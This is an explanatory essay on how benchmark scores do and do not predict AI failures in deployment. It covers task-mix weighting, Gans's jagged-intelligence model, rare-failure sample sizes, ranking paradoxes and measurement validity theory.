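# How Well Benchmark Scores Capture Failures in Deployment

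## Benchmark scores, deployment and what it means to capture a failure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Each system answers the same items, a grader marks the answers, and the average mark is the system's aggregate score. Capability benchmarks measure what a system can do, such as repair a program or answer a physics question. Safety benchmarks measure how often it does something it should not, such as explain how to build a weapon. Deployment follows testing, when people use the system for real tasks, with whatever software and procedures surround it. People choose systems partly by their scores, so it matters whether the scores reflect the failures that occur in deployment.

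Scores are appealing because a program can test a language model (a system that produces text in reply to text) on thousands of items without a human grader, then test later models under the same rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, gives scale and consistency as the main advantages. It also warns that once evaluators decide to automate the marking, they tend to drift towards measuring whatever a machine can mark, which may not be what they wanted to know.

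Many people who rely on benchmark scores never run the tests themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, alongside the engineers who build and install systems. It adds that benchmarks may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money, though they cannot serve every purpose. In August 2026 NIST released a draft framework to help organisations build their own evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The EU AI Act also calls for risk assessments based on "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks", which Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) cite in *Measuring what matters* as a sign of how much benchmarks now influence policy.

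### How a benchmark produces a score

Benchmark designers usually want to measure something that nobody can observe directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is how well the task and metric represent the phenomenon.

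For capability, a current example is the Intelligence Index, maintained by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index (November 2026) combines nine benchmarks. They include Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that a model must complete by typing commands into a computer; AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 factual questions; and GDP.pdf, which has 100 tasks about long professional documents. Each set is a small sample of the items that someone could have written. Few benchmarks sample whole jobs. Under 10% of the 445 that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

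Running such a test requires a harness, the software that gives the model each item, connects it to any tools and stops it after a set number of steps. The choice of harness can change the result. For GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis gives every model the extracted text of each page, with page images for models that can use them, while Surge AI, the company behind the test, sends the raw file to each provider's own document reader. The two companies also use different judges. Although the tasks are identical, Artificial Analysis warns readers against comparing its scores directly with Surge AI's.

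Some benchmarks are graded mechanically. Terminal-Bench runs a set of checks on the finished work, and one failed check fails the task. AutomationBench-AA has 657 office tasks in simulated business apps. A program inspects the final state of the apps and gives credit for each objective the model achieved, but the whole task scores zero if the model broke something it should have left alone. Grading GDP.pdf requires judgement, so a second language model checks the answers against 1,275 criteria across the 100 tasks.

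Then come the averages, in layers. Artificial Analysis runs each Terminal-Bench task three times and takes the share of the 198 attempts that pass. For GDP.pdf the headline figure is the share of 500 attempts that meet every criterion. The company also publishes the average share of criteria met, which can only be equal or higher for the same answers, so even at this stage the number depends on what someone decided to call a success. The nine results then feed four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category makes up a quarter of the index. Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of models, gives the figures for Mistral Large 4 under version 5.0:

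(40.6 + 18.9 + 13.0 + 31.7) ÷ 4 ≈ 26.0

A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same index, although a software firm and a consultancy would see very different products. The weights are also a choice. In September 2026, under version 4.3, Artificial Analysis gave coding 20% of the index and tasks for autonomous agents 30%; a month later, it gave each of the four categories 25%. The company believes its index is the most useful single comparison in existence, but also says it may not apply directly to every use case.

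AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, goes through the same stages with different arithmetic. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, describe its items as prompts for dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies in 12 hazard categories, from violent crime to specialised advice on health and law. MLCommons puts the number at over 24,000 prompts per language, half of them public for practice and half private for the official test. The exchange is as short as it could be: one prompt, one reply. Several language models then act as a jury and label each reply as violating or not violating a written standard. From the labels come two quantities:

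S = violating replies ÷ all replies × 100%

S\* = S ÷ S of a reference system

The reference score is the worse of the scores from the two best-scoring small models with open weights, which anyone can download and run. A system with an S\* of 0.5 or less is graded Very Good. Good runs from there up to 1.5, Fair from 1.5 up to 3, and Poor from 3 upwards. Excellent requires an S of at most 0.1%, regardless of the reference score. For example, if the reference score were 2% violating replies and a new system's were 0.8%, S\* would be 0.4 and the grade Very Good. Ghosh and colleagues intend the single top-level grade for non-specialists making yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to release or buy a system.

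### What deployment adds

Suppose an electricity supplier puts a chat assistant on its website, using a model that ranks near the top of the capability index and has a safety grade of Very Good. The assistant answers questions about bills and can ask the supplier's billing software to set up a payment plan for a household that has fallen behind. The software responds to every request with "accepted". For most households this means the plan is in place, but for those with prepayment meters, which cut the power when the credit runs out, it means only that a clerk will look at the request within the week. The assistant often misses the difference and tells customers with prepayment meters that their plan is in place. Some of them stop topping up and lose power.

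This is a deployment-specific failure, meaning that it depends on the tasks, users, site or surrounding system of a particular use. The same model might never make the mistake on another supplier's website, where the software returned "pending". By contrast, an assistant that adds up bills wrongly would probably do so in any deployment, and an arithmetic benchmark would have a fair chance of detecting the error.

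The billing software is the most obvious source of the failure, but the supplier's traffic also differs from a benchmark in its task mix, the share of each kind of task. Of 5,000 chats a day, most concern meter readings and house moves, and none are about physics. In 200 of them the customer asks for a payment plan, and 20 of those customers are in prepayment households. Much of this work is easier than the index, so the assistant may make fewer mistakes overall than its score would suggest, even though it makes this one. Artificial Analysis has partly addressed the difference in task mix with separate indexes for single professions. Its *Capability Indexes Methodology* weights each capability by how often it appears in a field's real tasks. In finance and accounting, for instance, 30% goes to multi-step office work and 25% to business knowledge. Such weighting would bring the index closer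 to the supplier's work, but the index would still contain no item about prepayment meters.

Users also write differently from people who write test items. A test writer normally includes what the model needs to know, whereas a customer in arrears may type "cant pay this month" and never mention the meter. AILuminate's prompts came from contractors, not from recorded conversations. In AA-Briefcase, an office-work benchmark that makes up 15% of the capability index, the model completes each task without talking to anyone, so it cannot ask for missing details. Users also differ from one another. In *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) imagine a company deciding whether to give a coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant solves 89% of the problems in a programming test and that engineers finish tickets 32% faster. These figures describe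 a single developer, but Mondal and Bhardwaj identify five groups with different goals, including junior engineers, security engineers and the people who will use the finished software.

Mistakes do more harm in some chats than in others, but an average score treats them alike unless its designers weight them. A false confirmation can leave a household without heating, while a wrong opening hour may only lead to an extra phone call. Designers can build these differences into a score if they anticipate the harm, as in AutomationBench-AA, which gives a zero for any broken guardrail. A score also describes only one version of a model on the day of the test. The supplier may later change its tariffs or install new billing software, and customers who have found the assistant reliable may stop checking what it tells them.

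A failure that is rare per conversation can still happen every day at high volume. If the assistant handles 5,000 chats a day and gives a false confirmation in 5 of them, the production rate (the frequency of a behaviour in real use) is 0.1%, or 100 per 100,000, which adds up to about 1,800 false confirmations a year. Yet a tester who drew 100 of these chats at random would have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing none, and with 1,000 chats the chance would still be 37%. AILuminate's threshold for Excellent is also 0.1%, but that is a share of replies to deliberately provocative prompts, while the supplier's figure is a share of ordinary conversations.

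### Four questions to put to a score

"Does the benchmark capture the failure?" can mean at least four things, and the supplier might care about any of them:

1. Ranking: of two systems, does the one with the better score fail less in this use?
2. Level: how often will a system fail here?
3. Trend: when a new model replaces the old one, will a given failure become more common or less?
4. Discovery: does a given kind of failure exist at all?

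When higher scores are better, ranking requires only that systems with higher scores have lower failure rates in the use at hand. Level requires more, because there must be a known rule for converting a score into a failure rate. Trend requires that when the score rises from one model to the next, the rate of the particular failure being studied falls, whatever happens to other failures. Discovery requires items that can provoke the failure and a grader that can recognise it. It makes sense to assess each piece of evidence on these four questions separately, because a score can do well on one and badly on another.

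Errors that distort AILuminate's violation rates can leave its ranking of systems intact. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the jury to miss few violating replies, which meant accepting many false alarms, so S probably overstates how often a system breaks the standard. But the same jury judges the reference system, so much of the bias cancels out in the ratio S\*. A buyer can therefore trust "better than the reference" more than the percentage. The percentage would also change depending on who uses the system. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the testing company PRISM Eval raised the effectiveness of attack prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of automatic refinement. The supplier's customers, who want to talk about their bills, would presumably trigger far fewer violations than the official prompts do.

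A test can also estimate failure rates fairly accurately without showing which system fails less often. If two assistants give 5 and 6 false confirmations a day, and the test is accurate to within one or two, the supplier would know roughly what to expect from either but not which to buy.

A benchmark can rank two models correctly overall without showing whether a particular failure is becoming more common. Suppose the model's maker releases a successor that gains five points on the capability index and writes warmer, more reassuring replies. The successor may be the better assistant overall and deserve its higher rank, even if false confirmations rise from 5 a day to 9. Anyone who inferred from the higher score that false confirmations had fallen would be wrong.

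Discovery is the hardest to get from the score itself, because designers settle the scoring rule before the test, and the average leaves out any mistake that nobody defined. Test logs are more promising. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to keep full logs and read them, since a reader can find failures, such as misread instructions, that may be invisible in the aggregate. In the supplier's case, a single tester with a prepayment account might have found the fault in an afternoon, but she would not have known how many households it would affect.

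## How averaging over tasks hides or overstates failures

A benchmark's overall score can mislead a buyer even if the benchmark measures every domain perfectly, so that a system scoring 95 on the translation items succeeds at 95% of translation tasks in any office that uses it. The error arises because the benchmark's designers decided how much each domain counts, and the buyer's work has a different mix of tasks. When that mix is the only difference between test and use, simple algebra gives the size and direction of the error.

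### The gap between two task mixes

Let w be the share of each domain in the benchmark, v its share in the deployment, and L the system's loss in that domain, which here means the percentage of tasks it fails. Summing over domains:

benchmark loss = Σ wL

deployed loss = Σ vL

gap = Σ vL − Σ wL = Σ w(v/w − 1)L

A ratio v/w of 2 means that a domain is twice as common in the deployment as in the benchmark. With the benchmark's shares as weights, the ratios average exactly 1, because Σ w(v/w) = Σ v = 1. The last expression therefore takes each ratio's distance from its mean, multiplies it by the loss and averages the products. That is the definition of a covariance:

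gap = Cov_w(v/w, L)

The gap is positive, meaning the system fails more in use than its score implies, when the system tends to fail more in the domains that are more common in deployment than in the benchmark. The gap is zero when the benchmark and the deployment have the same mix of tasks. It is also zero when the system fails equally often in every domain, and a buyer can then ignore the task mix.

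For example, a system might score 95 on translation, 95 on summarising, 95 on letter writing and 55 on spreadsheets. If each domain makes up a quarter of the benchmark, the average is 85. An accountancy firm and a publisher both consider buying it:

| | Spreadsheets | Each other domain | Score | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 25% | 25% | 85 | |
| Accountancy firm | 70% | 10% | 67 | +18 |
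| Publisher | 10% | 30% | 91 | −6 |

Spreadsheet tasks make up 25% of the benchmark but 70% of the accountants' work. The model fails 45% of spreadsheet tasks and 5% of other tasks, so it fails 33% of the accountants' tasks, compared with 15% of the benchmark's. Spreadsheets are only 10% of the publisher's work, so the model fails 9% of the publisher's tasks. Neither firm could have worked out its own failure rate from the overall benchmark score of 85% alone.

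Averaging can also produce the wrong ranking of systems for a particular buyer. A rival that scores 80 in all four domains has the lower average, but it is the better purchase for the accountants (80 against 67) and the worse one for the publisher (80 against 91). The two systems score the same for a firm that does 37.5% of its work in spreadsheets. The average can also rise from one version to the next while performance falls for some users. A successor that scores 99 in the three strong domains and 50 on spreadsheets would raise the average to almost 87 but lower the accountants' figure from 67 to just under 65.

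The economist Joshua Gans writes in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that an organisation suffers a bigger loss than the benchmark implies if, and only if, its most common tasks are the system's weakest ones. Read literally, this is a little too strong, because the result depends on how a firm's shares of work compare with the benchmark's. The system would score 81 for a firm with half its work in translation, 35% in spreadsheets and the rest split between the other two domains. That is below the benchmark's 85, even though the system is good at translation, the firm's most common task.

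### Gans's bridge

So far the gap could have either sign, but *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a reason to expect it to be positive. The paper begins with a bridge made of repeating 2-metre and 8-metre spans, where the long spans sag and are dangerous. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the walker's safety limit is 6 metres, the engineer's average wrongly suggests that the bridge is safe. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox, which also explains why a passenger who arrives at a random time tends to land in one of the longer intervals between buses.

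In the formal model, tasks lie along a line and the pylons are points where the AI model knows the right answer. Between two known points it interpolates. Gans lets the true answer wander along the line as a Brownian motion, a jagged random path on which the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart they are. In a gap of length X, the expected squared error at a distance d from one end is

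d(X − d)/X

This is zero at both ends and X/4 in the middle, and its average over the gap is X/6.

If the known points fall at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length, the average gap is 1/λ. A task at a random place on the line is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so the gap around it has an average length of 2/λ. The expected error is therefore 1/(3λ), twice the 1/(6λ) that comes from putting the average gap into X/6. For other patterns of gaps, the average gap is multiplied by 1 + CV² instead of 2, where CV is the standard deviation of the gap lengths divided by their mean. The bridge has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3, so CV is 0.6 and the multiplier is 1.36, which turns 5 into 6.8. With perfectly even spacing, the multiplier is 1 and the two averages are equal.

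In these terms, a larger model has more known points. Doubling their density shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, so the engineer's average falls to 2.5 metres and the walker's to 3.4. The difference between the averages halves, but their ratio is still 1.36. Gans uses this to explain how surprising failures can persist while benchmark results improve.

He also concludes that a developer judged by the engineer's average has no reason to prefer fixing the long span, which may also be the more expensive one to repair. Suppose the developer can add one pylon to the 10-metre stretch. Putting it in the middle of the long span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres, and the walker's average drops from 6.8 to 3.6. Putting it in the middle of the short span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres, and the walker's average only drops to 6.6. The engineer's average is 3.3 in both cases.

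### How far the model applies

The bridge is a special case of the covariance identity. The engineer gives the two spans equal weight and the walker gives them 0.2 and 0.8, so the ratio v/w is 0.4 for the safer span and 1.6 for the more dangerous one. The covariance is 1.8, the difference between the walker's average of 6.8 and the engineer's average of 5. It cannot be negative in Gans's model, because he assumes that the length of a gap determines both how often users land in it and how badly the AI model does there. The result depends mostly on this assumption, so it matters whether real benchmarks and users fit it.

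The result requires an evaluator who counts every gap equally. Gans compares this with language test suites such as GLUE and BIG-bench, which give every task equal weight in the average. Gans treats a test suite's domains as analogous to gaps without measuring either, although a domain is a topic that someone chose and a gap is a stretch between two things a particular model knows. An evaluator who drew tasks at random from the line would hit long gaps as often as users do, so the bias would disappear. Gans accepts that Chatbot Arena, where visitors type their own prompts and vote between two replies, comes closer to this. BIG-bench could be biased in the opposite direction, since many of its 204 tasks are deliberately rare.

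The model also assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line, which may not be true. Developers can collect training data on the questions customers ask most. Known points would then be densest where users' tasks are most common, and a benchmark that weights all tasks equally could overstate how often users encounter failures.

Users who can see where a model is weak can avoid those regions. A walker who can see the pylons will cross only the 2-metre spans, so the average span he crosses is 2 metres, better than even the engineer's figure. Gans shows that a perfectly informed user gets some value from any AI model, however sparse its knowledge. A user who can't see the gaps should not rely on the model until its density of known points is twice what would seem sufficient from the engineer's average. Most people are somewhere between the two. They learn from experience which requests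 are safe, and if they then avoid the others, they may never find out that a new version handles them correctly. The electricity customers in the earlier example are close to the user who can't see the gaps, because a confirmation looks the same on their screens whether or not the payment plan exists.

The factor of two therefore follows from assuming random coverage and blind use, so it is not a suitable correction for real scores. Gans notes that ordinary leaderboards do not usually show how uneven a model's coverage is. His other abstract makes a more modest claim, that the gap depends on where an organisation's work overlaps with a system's weaknesses. This claim requires much weaker assumptions and is easier to defend.

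### Failures too rare for the sample

A benchmark can match the buyer's task mix perfectly and still miss a failure because it has too few items. If a system fails at a true rate p, the chance that 500 random, independent items show no failure at all is (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.6%

A perfect result on 500 items is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate as high as about 0.6%. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of items. For the electricity supplier's assistant, with 5,000 chats a day, 0.6% would mean 30 false confirmations a day, six times the actual number. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 items without a failure. Developers usually give production rates per 100,000 responses, and ruling out a rate of one failure per 100,000 would take about 300,000 items without a failure.

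Many capability tests are far smaller. A perfect result on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench would still be compatible with a failure rate of 4.4%. Running each task three times helps less than tripling the number of tasks, because the extra runs provide no information about tasks outside the set.

The formula also assumes that the results of different tasks are independent, which is often false. SWE-bench Verified has 500 software-repair tasks, but *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that they come from only 12 code repositories and that results can be correlated among tasks that share a codebase. In the extreme case, where every task in a repository succeeds or fails together, the 500 tasks amount to 12 observations, and a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%. The correct upper limit is between 0.6% and 22%, and the number of tasks alone is not enough to determine it.

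Averages are especially likely to hide failures in domains with few test items. If only 25 of a benchmark's 500 items cover one kind of task, a model could pass all 25 and still have a failure rate of 11% on that kind of task. Averages can also hide differences between groups of people, and several studies have measured large ones in systems with good average scores.

A tester who suspects a particular failure can detect it much more reliably with targeted tests than with random sampling. The supplier's assistant gets 5 of its 20 daily prepayment requests wrong. A random sample of 500 chats would miss the fault about 61% of the time, but 20 test conversations about prepayment plans would miss it only 0.3% of the time. Roughly 25% of the test conversations would fail, and since such requests make up 0.4% of traffic, the fault affects about 0.1% of all chats. Unlike random sampling, this method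 works only if someone thinks to test prepayment requests.

### When the total reverses every part

Failure counts from real use can mislead even more than a benchmark average. Suppose the supplier buys a better assistant and, because it is better, sends it most of the hard chats. After 1,000 chats each, the results are:

| | Simple chats handled correctly | Hard chats handled correctly | All chats |
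|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 810 of 900 (90%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 86% |
| New assistant | 95 of 100 (95%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 63.5% |

The new assistant is better at both kinds of chat but looks much worse overall. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses in the total because the two sides have different proportions of each group. Here the totals mostly reflect which assistant handled more of the hard chats. With equal numbers of simple and hard chats, the old assistant would score 70% and the new one 77.5%.

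This reversal cannot happen on a fixed benchmark, because every system answers the same items. If one system is ahead in every domain, it stays ahead under any common set of weights. Raw figures from deployment lack this advantage. Customers may bring harder problems to an assistant once they trust it, so its overall failure rate can rise even as it improves at each kind of task.

The protection disappears if systems can decline items and the score counts only answered items. Each system is then scored on a different mix of tasks, and one that declines the hard items can look better than one that attempts them. Gans recommends publishing both the share of tasks for which people rely on the system and its value on those tasks, which would expose a system that looks good because it declines items.

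### Ranking by wins instead of averages

An average lets a gain in one domain offset an equal loss in another. Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, call this an unspoken utilitarian principle and propose voting rules as an alternative. Voting rules are attractive when scores are hard to compare across tests. Five points on an easy test may be worth less than five on a hard one, but it is usually clear which system did better on each.

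Voting has well-known troubles of its own. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task as a voter and each model as a candidate. Some benchmarks, which they call cardinal, average the scores. Others, which they call ordinal, use only the order of the models on each task, often by counting how frequently a model beats its rivals. For ordinal benchmarks they adapt a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow proved about elections in 1950. With at least three tasks and three models, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

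- it produces a ranking for every possible set of task results
- if one model beats another on every task, it ranks higher overall
- no single task dictates the result
- the order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task, whatever other models are in the table

Popular benchmarks violate the last condition, as an example from the paper shows. Three models, A, B and C, are ranked on nine tasks. The order is A, B, C on four tasks, B, C, A on three, and C, A, B on two. A model gets one win for each model it beats on a task, so A and B have 10 wins each and C has 7. A fourth model, D, is then added, which always finishes behind B but beats A on three tasks. B gains nine wins and A gains six, so B leads A by 19 to 16 (the paper prints 17 for A, but its rankings give 16). Adding D breaks the tie between A and B, even though the results of A, B and C against each other are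 the same on every task.

In the same example, A beats B on six of the nine tasks, B beats C on seven, and C beats A on five, so the models can't be ranked by which one wins the majority of tasks in each pair.

Averaging scores avoids circular rankings, but the result depends on each task's scale. Suppose A scores 90 and 60 on two yes-or-no tests, while B scores 70 and 75. A has the higher average, 75 to 72.5. If someone replaces half the answer key of the first test with random labels, both models can expect 50% on that half, and their expected scores on the test fall to 70 and 60. A still leads on the first test and trails on the second, but B now has the higher average, 67.5 to 65. Zhang and Hardt made changes of this kind to seven cardinal benchmarks and tested eleven ordinal ones by varying which models were included. They found that the more the order of the models differed between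 a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking could shift under changes that should not matter.

A buyer with unusual needs would want a benchmark to cover many different kinds of work, but such breadth tends to make the single overall ranking less stable. The results for each separate task remain just as useful.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) reply in *Beyond Arrow* that the theorem concerns every conceivable set of results, while real results have more structure. They studied 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, treating measures such as accuracy, speed and length of reply as the voters. In formal logic, they found a circle: GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The team searched for such cases and found at least one circle in 51 of the 57 subjects, and in 44 subjects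 they found that adding a model could reverse the order of two others.

Across nearly 200,000 combinations of models, measures and subjects, however, majority comparison gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, against 67% for random orderings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, but only 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. So circular rankings are uncommon when the measures capture nearly the same thing, and more likely when they involve a trade-off. Gordienko and colleagues warn that even where a helpful pattern held in all 57 subjects, its underlying rate might be as low as 93.7%, for the same reason that 500 items without a failure do not prove a failure rate of zero.

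The reply treats measures of performance within a subject as voters, whereas Zhang and Hardt treat tasks as voters, so it does not refute their finding. It is still useful because it implies that evaluators should check whether a consistent ranking exists and, if there is none, publish a shortlist from which buyers can choose according to their priorities. Even a consistent ranking does not show how often the top-ranked model fails.

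### Giving users the domain scores

If the trouble comes from someone else's weights, the obvious remedy is to let users supply their own. Gans argues that providers should report performance by task category so that organisations can do this. The calculation is short:

score for this deployment = Σ v × domain score

Weighting spreadsheets at 70% and each other domain at 10% gives the accountants 67, the right answer in the example. They can do the same for every rival, which corrects the ranking as well as the score. Firms might take the weights from usage logs. Those without logs can at least ask for the spread of domain scores or the worst few, because an average of 85 that includes a 55 needs more checking than one whose domain scores all fall between 83 and 87. Gans also suggests weighting by the cost of errors, and reporting tests of rare but serious failures separately so that good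 results elsewhere cannot offset them. The profession-specific indexes that Artificial Analysis publishes already apply the same idea, with weights for a typical firm in each field.

Reweighting makes the score less precise. If each of the four domains has 100 independent items, the overall average has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The accountants' reweighted score has a standard error of about 3.5 points because it depends mostly on the 100 spreadsheet items. Mistakes in the weights also change the score. If spreadsheets are really 60% of the firm's work, the correct score is 71.

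Reweighting cannot correct for a domain that has no items, because w is zero and v/w is undefined. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the broadest of a group of benchmarks for autonomous agents covered 47.8% of human work activities, and that all of them together covered 56.5%, which leaves 43.5% with no items to reweight.

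A harder problem is that tasks can differ within a domain. All the calculations so far assumed that the system does as well on a firm's own spreadsheets as on the benchmark's. Write L′ for the loss on the firm's own tasks, and the full gap has two parts:

gap = Σ (v − w)L + Σ v(L′ − L)

Reweighting corrects for the difference in task mix but not for differences in difficulty within each type of task. If the accountants' files are old and badly labelled, and their other work is also harder than the test items, the system might score 45 on spreadsheets and 85 elsewhere. Its actual average would then be 57, though the reweighted forecast would still be 67. If the spreadsheets were instead simple enough for it to score 75, and its score on other work matched the benchmark, the average would be 81.

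*Harder Than the Task* (2026) separates a task's technical difficulty from its organisational difficulty, which comes from the conditions around the work, such as the need to coordinate with other people. According to the paper, benchmarks may contain realistic and technically hard tasks but leave organisational difficulty largely unmeasured. Two firms could therefore give a system the same kind of spreadsheet and see different failure rates if only one of them requires a colleague to approve the figures before anyone can use them.

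Weights can account for differences between domains but not within them, so splitting a domain into smaller categories can sometimes help. A test of payment plans that included only customers with ordinary meters might give the supplier's assistant 100%, and no choice of weights would reveal the 2.5% of plan requests that it gets wrong. Splitting the category by meter type would reveal them, but only if someone knows that the meter matters and writes enough items for each type. Even zero failures on 25 prepayment items would still be consistent with a failure rate of 11%.

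## What measurement theory requires before a score supports a claim about use

Even a reweighted benchmark score doesn't show whether the test items resemble a firm's own tasks. Psychologists and educational researchers faced the same problem with intelligence tests and school exams, and they treat it as a question of validity. Most of them consider validity a property of a claim based on a score, so the same test can support one claim but not another.

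Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 90% on a legal test, and a law firm concludes that the model is safe for legal research. A grader compares the model's answer to each test question with a reference answer. Each question comes with the relevant statutes and cases, but in real research someone has to find the cases first.

### Validating a claim instead of a test

In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences" (quoted in Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, *Measurement to Meaning*, 2025). If a model scores 90% on questions that supply the relevant legal cases, that is good evidence that it would get about nine in ten new questions of the same kind right. It is weaker evidence that the model would do as well if it had to search for the cases itself, and even weaker evidence that a client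 could rely on the result.

Samuel Messick, writing in 1995, made the use of scores and its consequences part of the same judgement. Michael Kane's version, from 2013, is the easiest to apply. The evaluator writes out the proposed interpretation and use as a series of inferences, each with its assumptions, and supports each in proportion to how much it claims. For the law firm the series might run:

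1. The grader marked the answers correctly.
2. The model would score about 90% on other questions like these.
3. A model that answers such questions well also does legal research well.
4. It still does so inside the firm's software, with the firm's database.
5. After a lawyer's review, the remaining errors are few and mild enough to accept.

The developer's test provides evidence about similar questions but none about research, the firm's software or its lawyers. Even the grading needs supporting evidence when a language model does it. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines this problem. Kane warned that strong evidence for one part of an argument does not make up for weakness in another, so another 50,000 questions with the cases attached would hardly help the firm.

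Denny Borsboom and two colleagues disagreed with this view in 2004, arguing that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The philosopher Timo Freiesleben finds this hard to apply to language models, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than merely behave as people do when they reason (*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, 2026). Researchers have traced narrow behaviours, such as addition, to particular parts of a model, but have not convincingly done the same for anything as broad as reasoning.

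### Content, construct, prediction and consequences

Psychologists sort the evidence for a claim into several kinds, and the law firm's claim looks different under each.

Content validity is the degree to which a test's items cover the work the test is meant to represent. Legal research, for example, involves identifying the issue, searching for current law, distinguishing a controlling case from a similar one, and linking each statement to a passage that supports it. A test that supplies the cases doesn't measure the ability to search for them, no matter how many questions it has.

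A legal benchmark has construct validity if its scores measure legal reasoning. A model might score 90% because it reasons well about law, or because the questions and answers were in its training data. Evaluators usually check whether the scores correlate with other tests of legal reasoning (convergent validity) and not with tests of unrelated skills (discriminant validity). But tests that share a flaw can agree and still be wrong. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Many count arrests as if they were crimes, so their scores would probably agree with one another even where they are all wrong. Two legal tests that both supply the relevant cases would have the same problem, because neither tests whether the model can find those cases itself.

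Predictive validity is how well a score predicts an outcome outside the test, such as the share of the firm's memos with a serious defect. To check it, several models with different scores must work on the same requests. If the available models all score between 88 and 91, even a real relation between score and outcome may be too weak to detect.

Consequential validity covers what happens once people act on the score. Lawyers who have heard about the 90% may read the drafts less carefully. To raise the score, developers may train their next models on questions with the cases attached and neglect search. Either change could stop a test from predicting defects well, even if it did so when the firm adopted it.

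Researchers label these kinds of evidence differently. Jacobs and Wallach put seven aspects, including prediction and consequences, under construct validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues treat construct validity as one of five separate types. A reader who sees a benchmark described as having "construct validity" should therefore check which evidence the writer means.

### How the theory entered AI evaluation

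Jacobs and Wallach applied the theory to software that makes decisions about people. Their main distinction is between a construct, the property someone wants to measure, and its operationalisation, the observable quantity that stands in for it. For example, some American hospital programmes give extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and several risk models measured need by predicting future cost of care. But Black patients often had much lower costs than white patients with the same needs, partly because they had less access to care. In one model that Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the patients selected for extra help were Black.

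A model of this kind could predict costs accurately for patients it had never seen and still choose the wrong people. Jacobs and Wallach therefore separate predictive validity from out-of-sample prediction, the usual check in machine learning, in which developers test on data they held back. Held-back data reflect the same original choice of what to measure. Similarly, a legal test with secret questions can rule out memorised answers, but it still gives the model the cases along with the questions.

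In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examine benchmarks that supposedly measure general ability. They compare ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, and the language suite GLUE to the museum in the *Sesame Street* storybook that gave the paper its title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Shared tests in AI began with practical jobs such as speech recognition and translation, where one could compare the test with the job. There is no specific job to compare with a test of "general language understanding", and the designers of general benchmarks tended to build them from whatever tasks were available.

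Raji and colleagues' argument works well against claims of generality but is less informative about any particular use. They do not deny that the benchmarks are useful. A badly assembled collection of tasks might still rank models correctly for a law firm, and only a comparison with the firm's results would show whether it does.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish a loose background concept, a precise definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the resulting measurements. They argue that the trouble arises because AI researchers often skip the definition and go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. The law firm's loose concept is "safe for research". A precise definition might be that every memo cites all the controlling cases and that each cited passage supports the statement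 attached to it. Writing this definition down makes it obvious that the developer's test measures something else.

Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim and work back to the evidence. They first ask whether the claim concerns a criterion, which evaluators can measure directly, or a construct. They then compare it with what the test measured. Their example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry:

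| Claim from a high GPQA score | Evidence that matters most |
|---|---|
| The model can answer other questions of this kind | Coverage of the subjects; similar results in other settings |
| It would do well in a PhD qualifying exam | A measured relation between GPQA scores and exam results |
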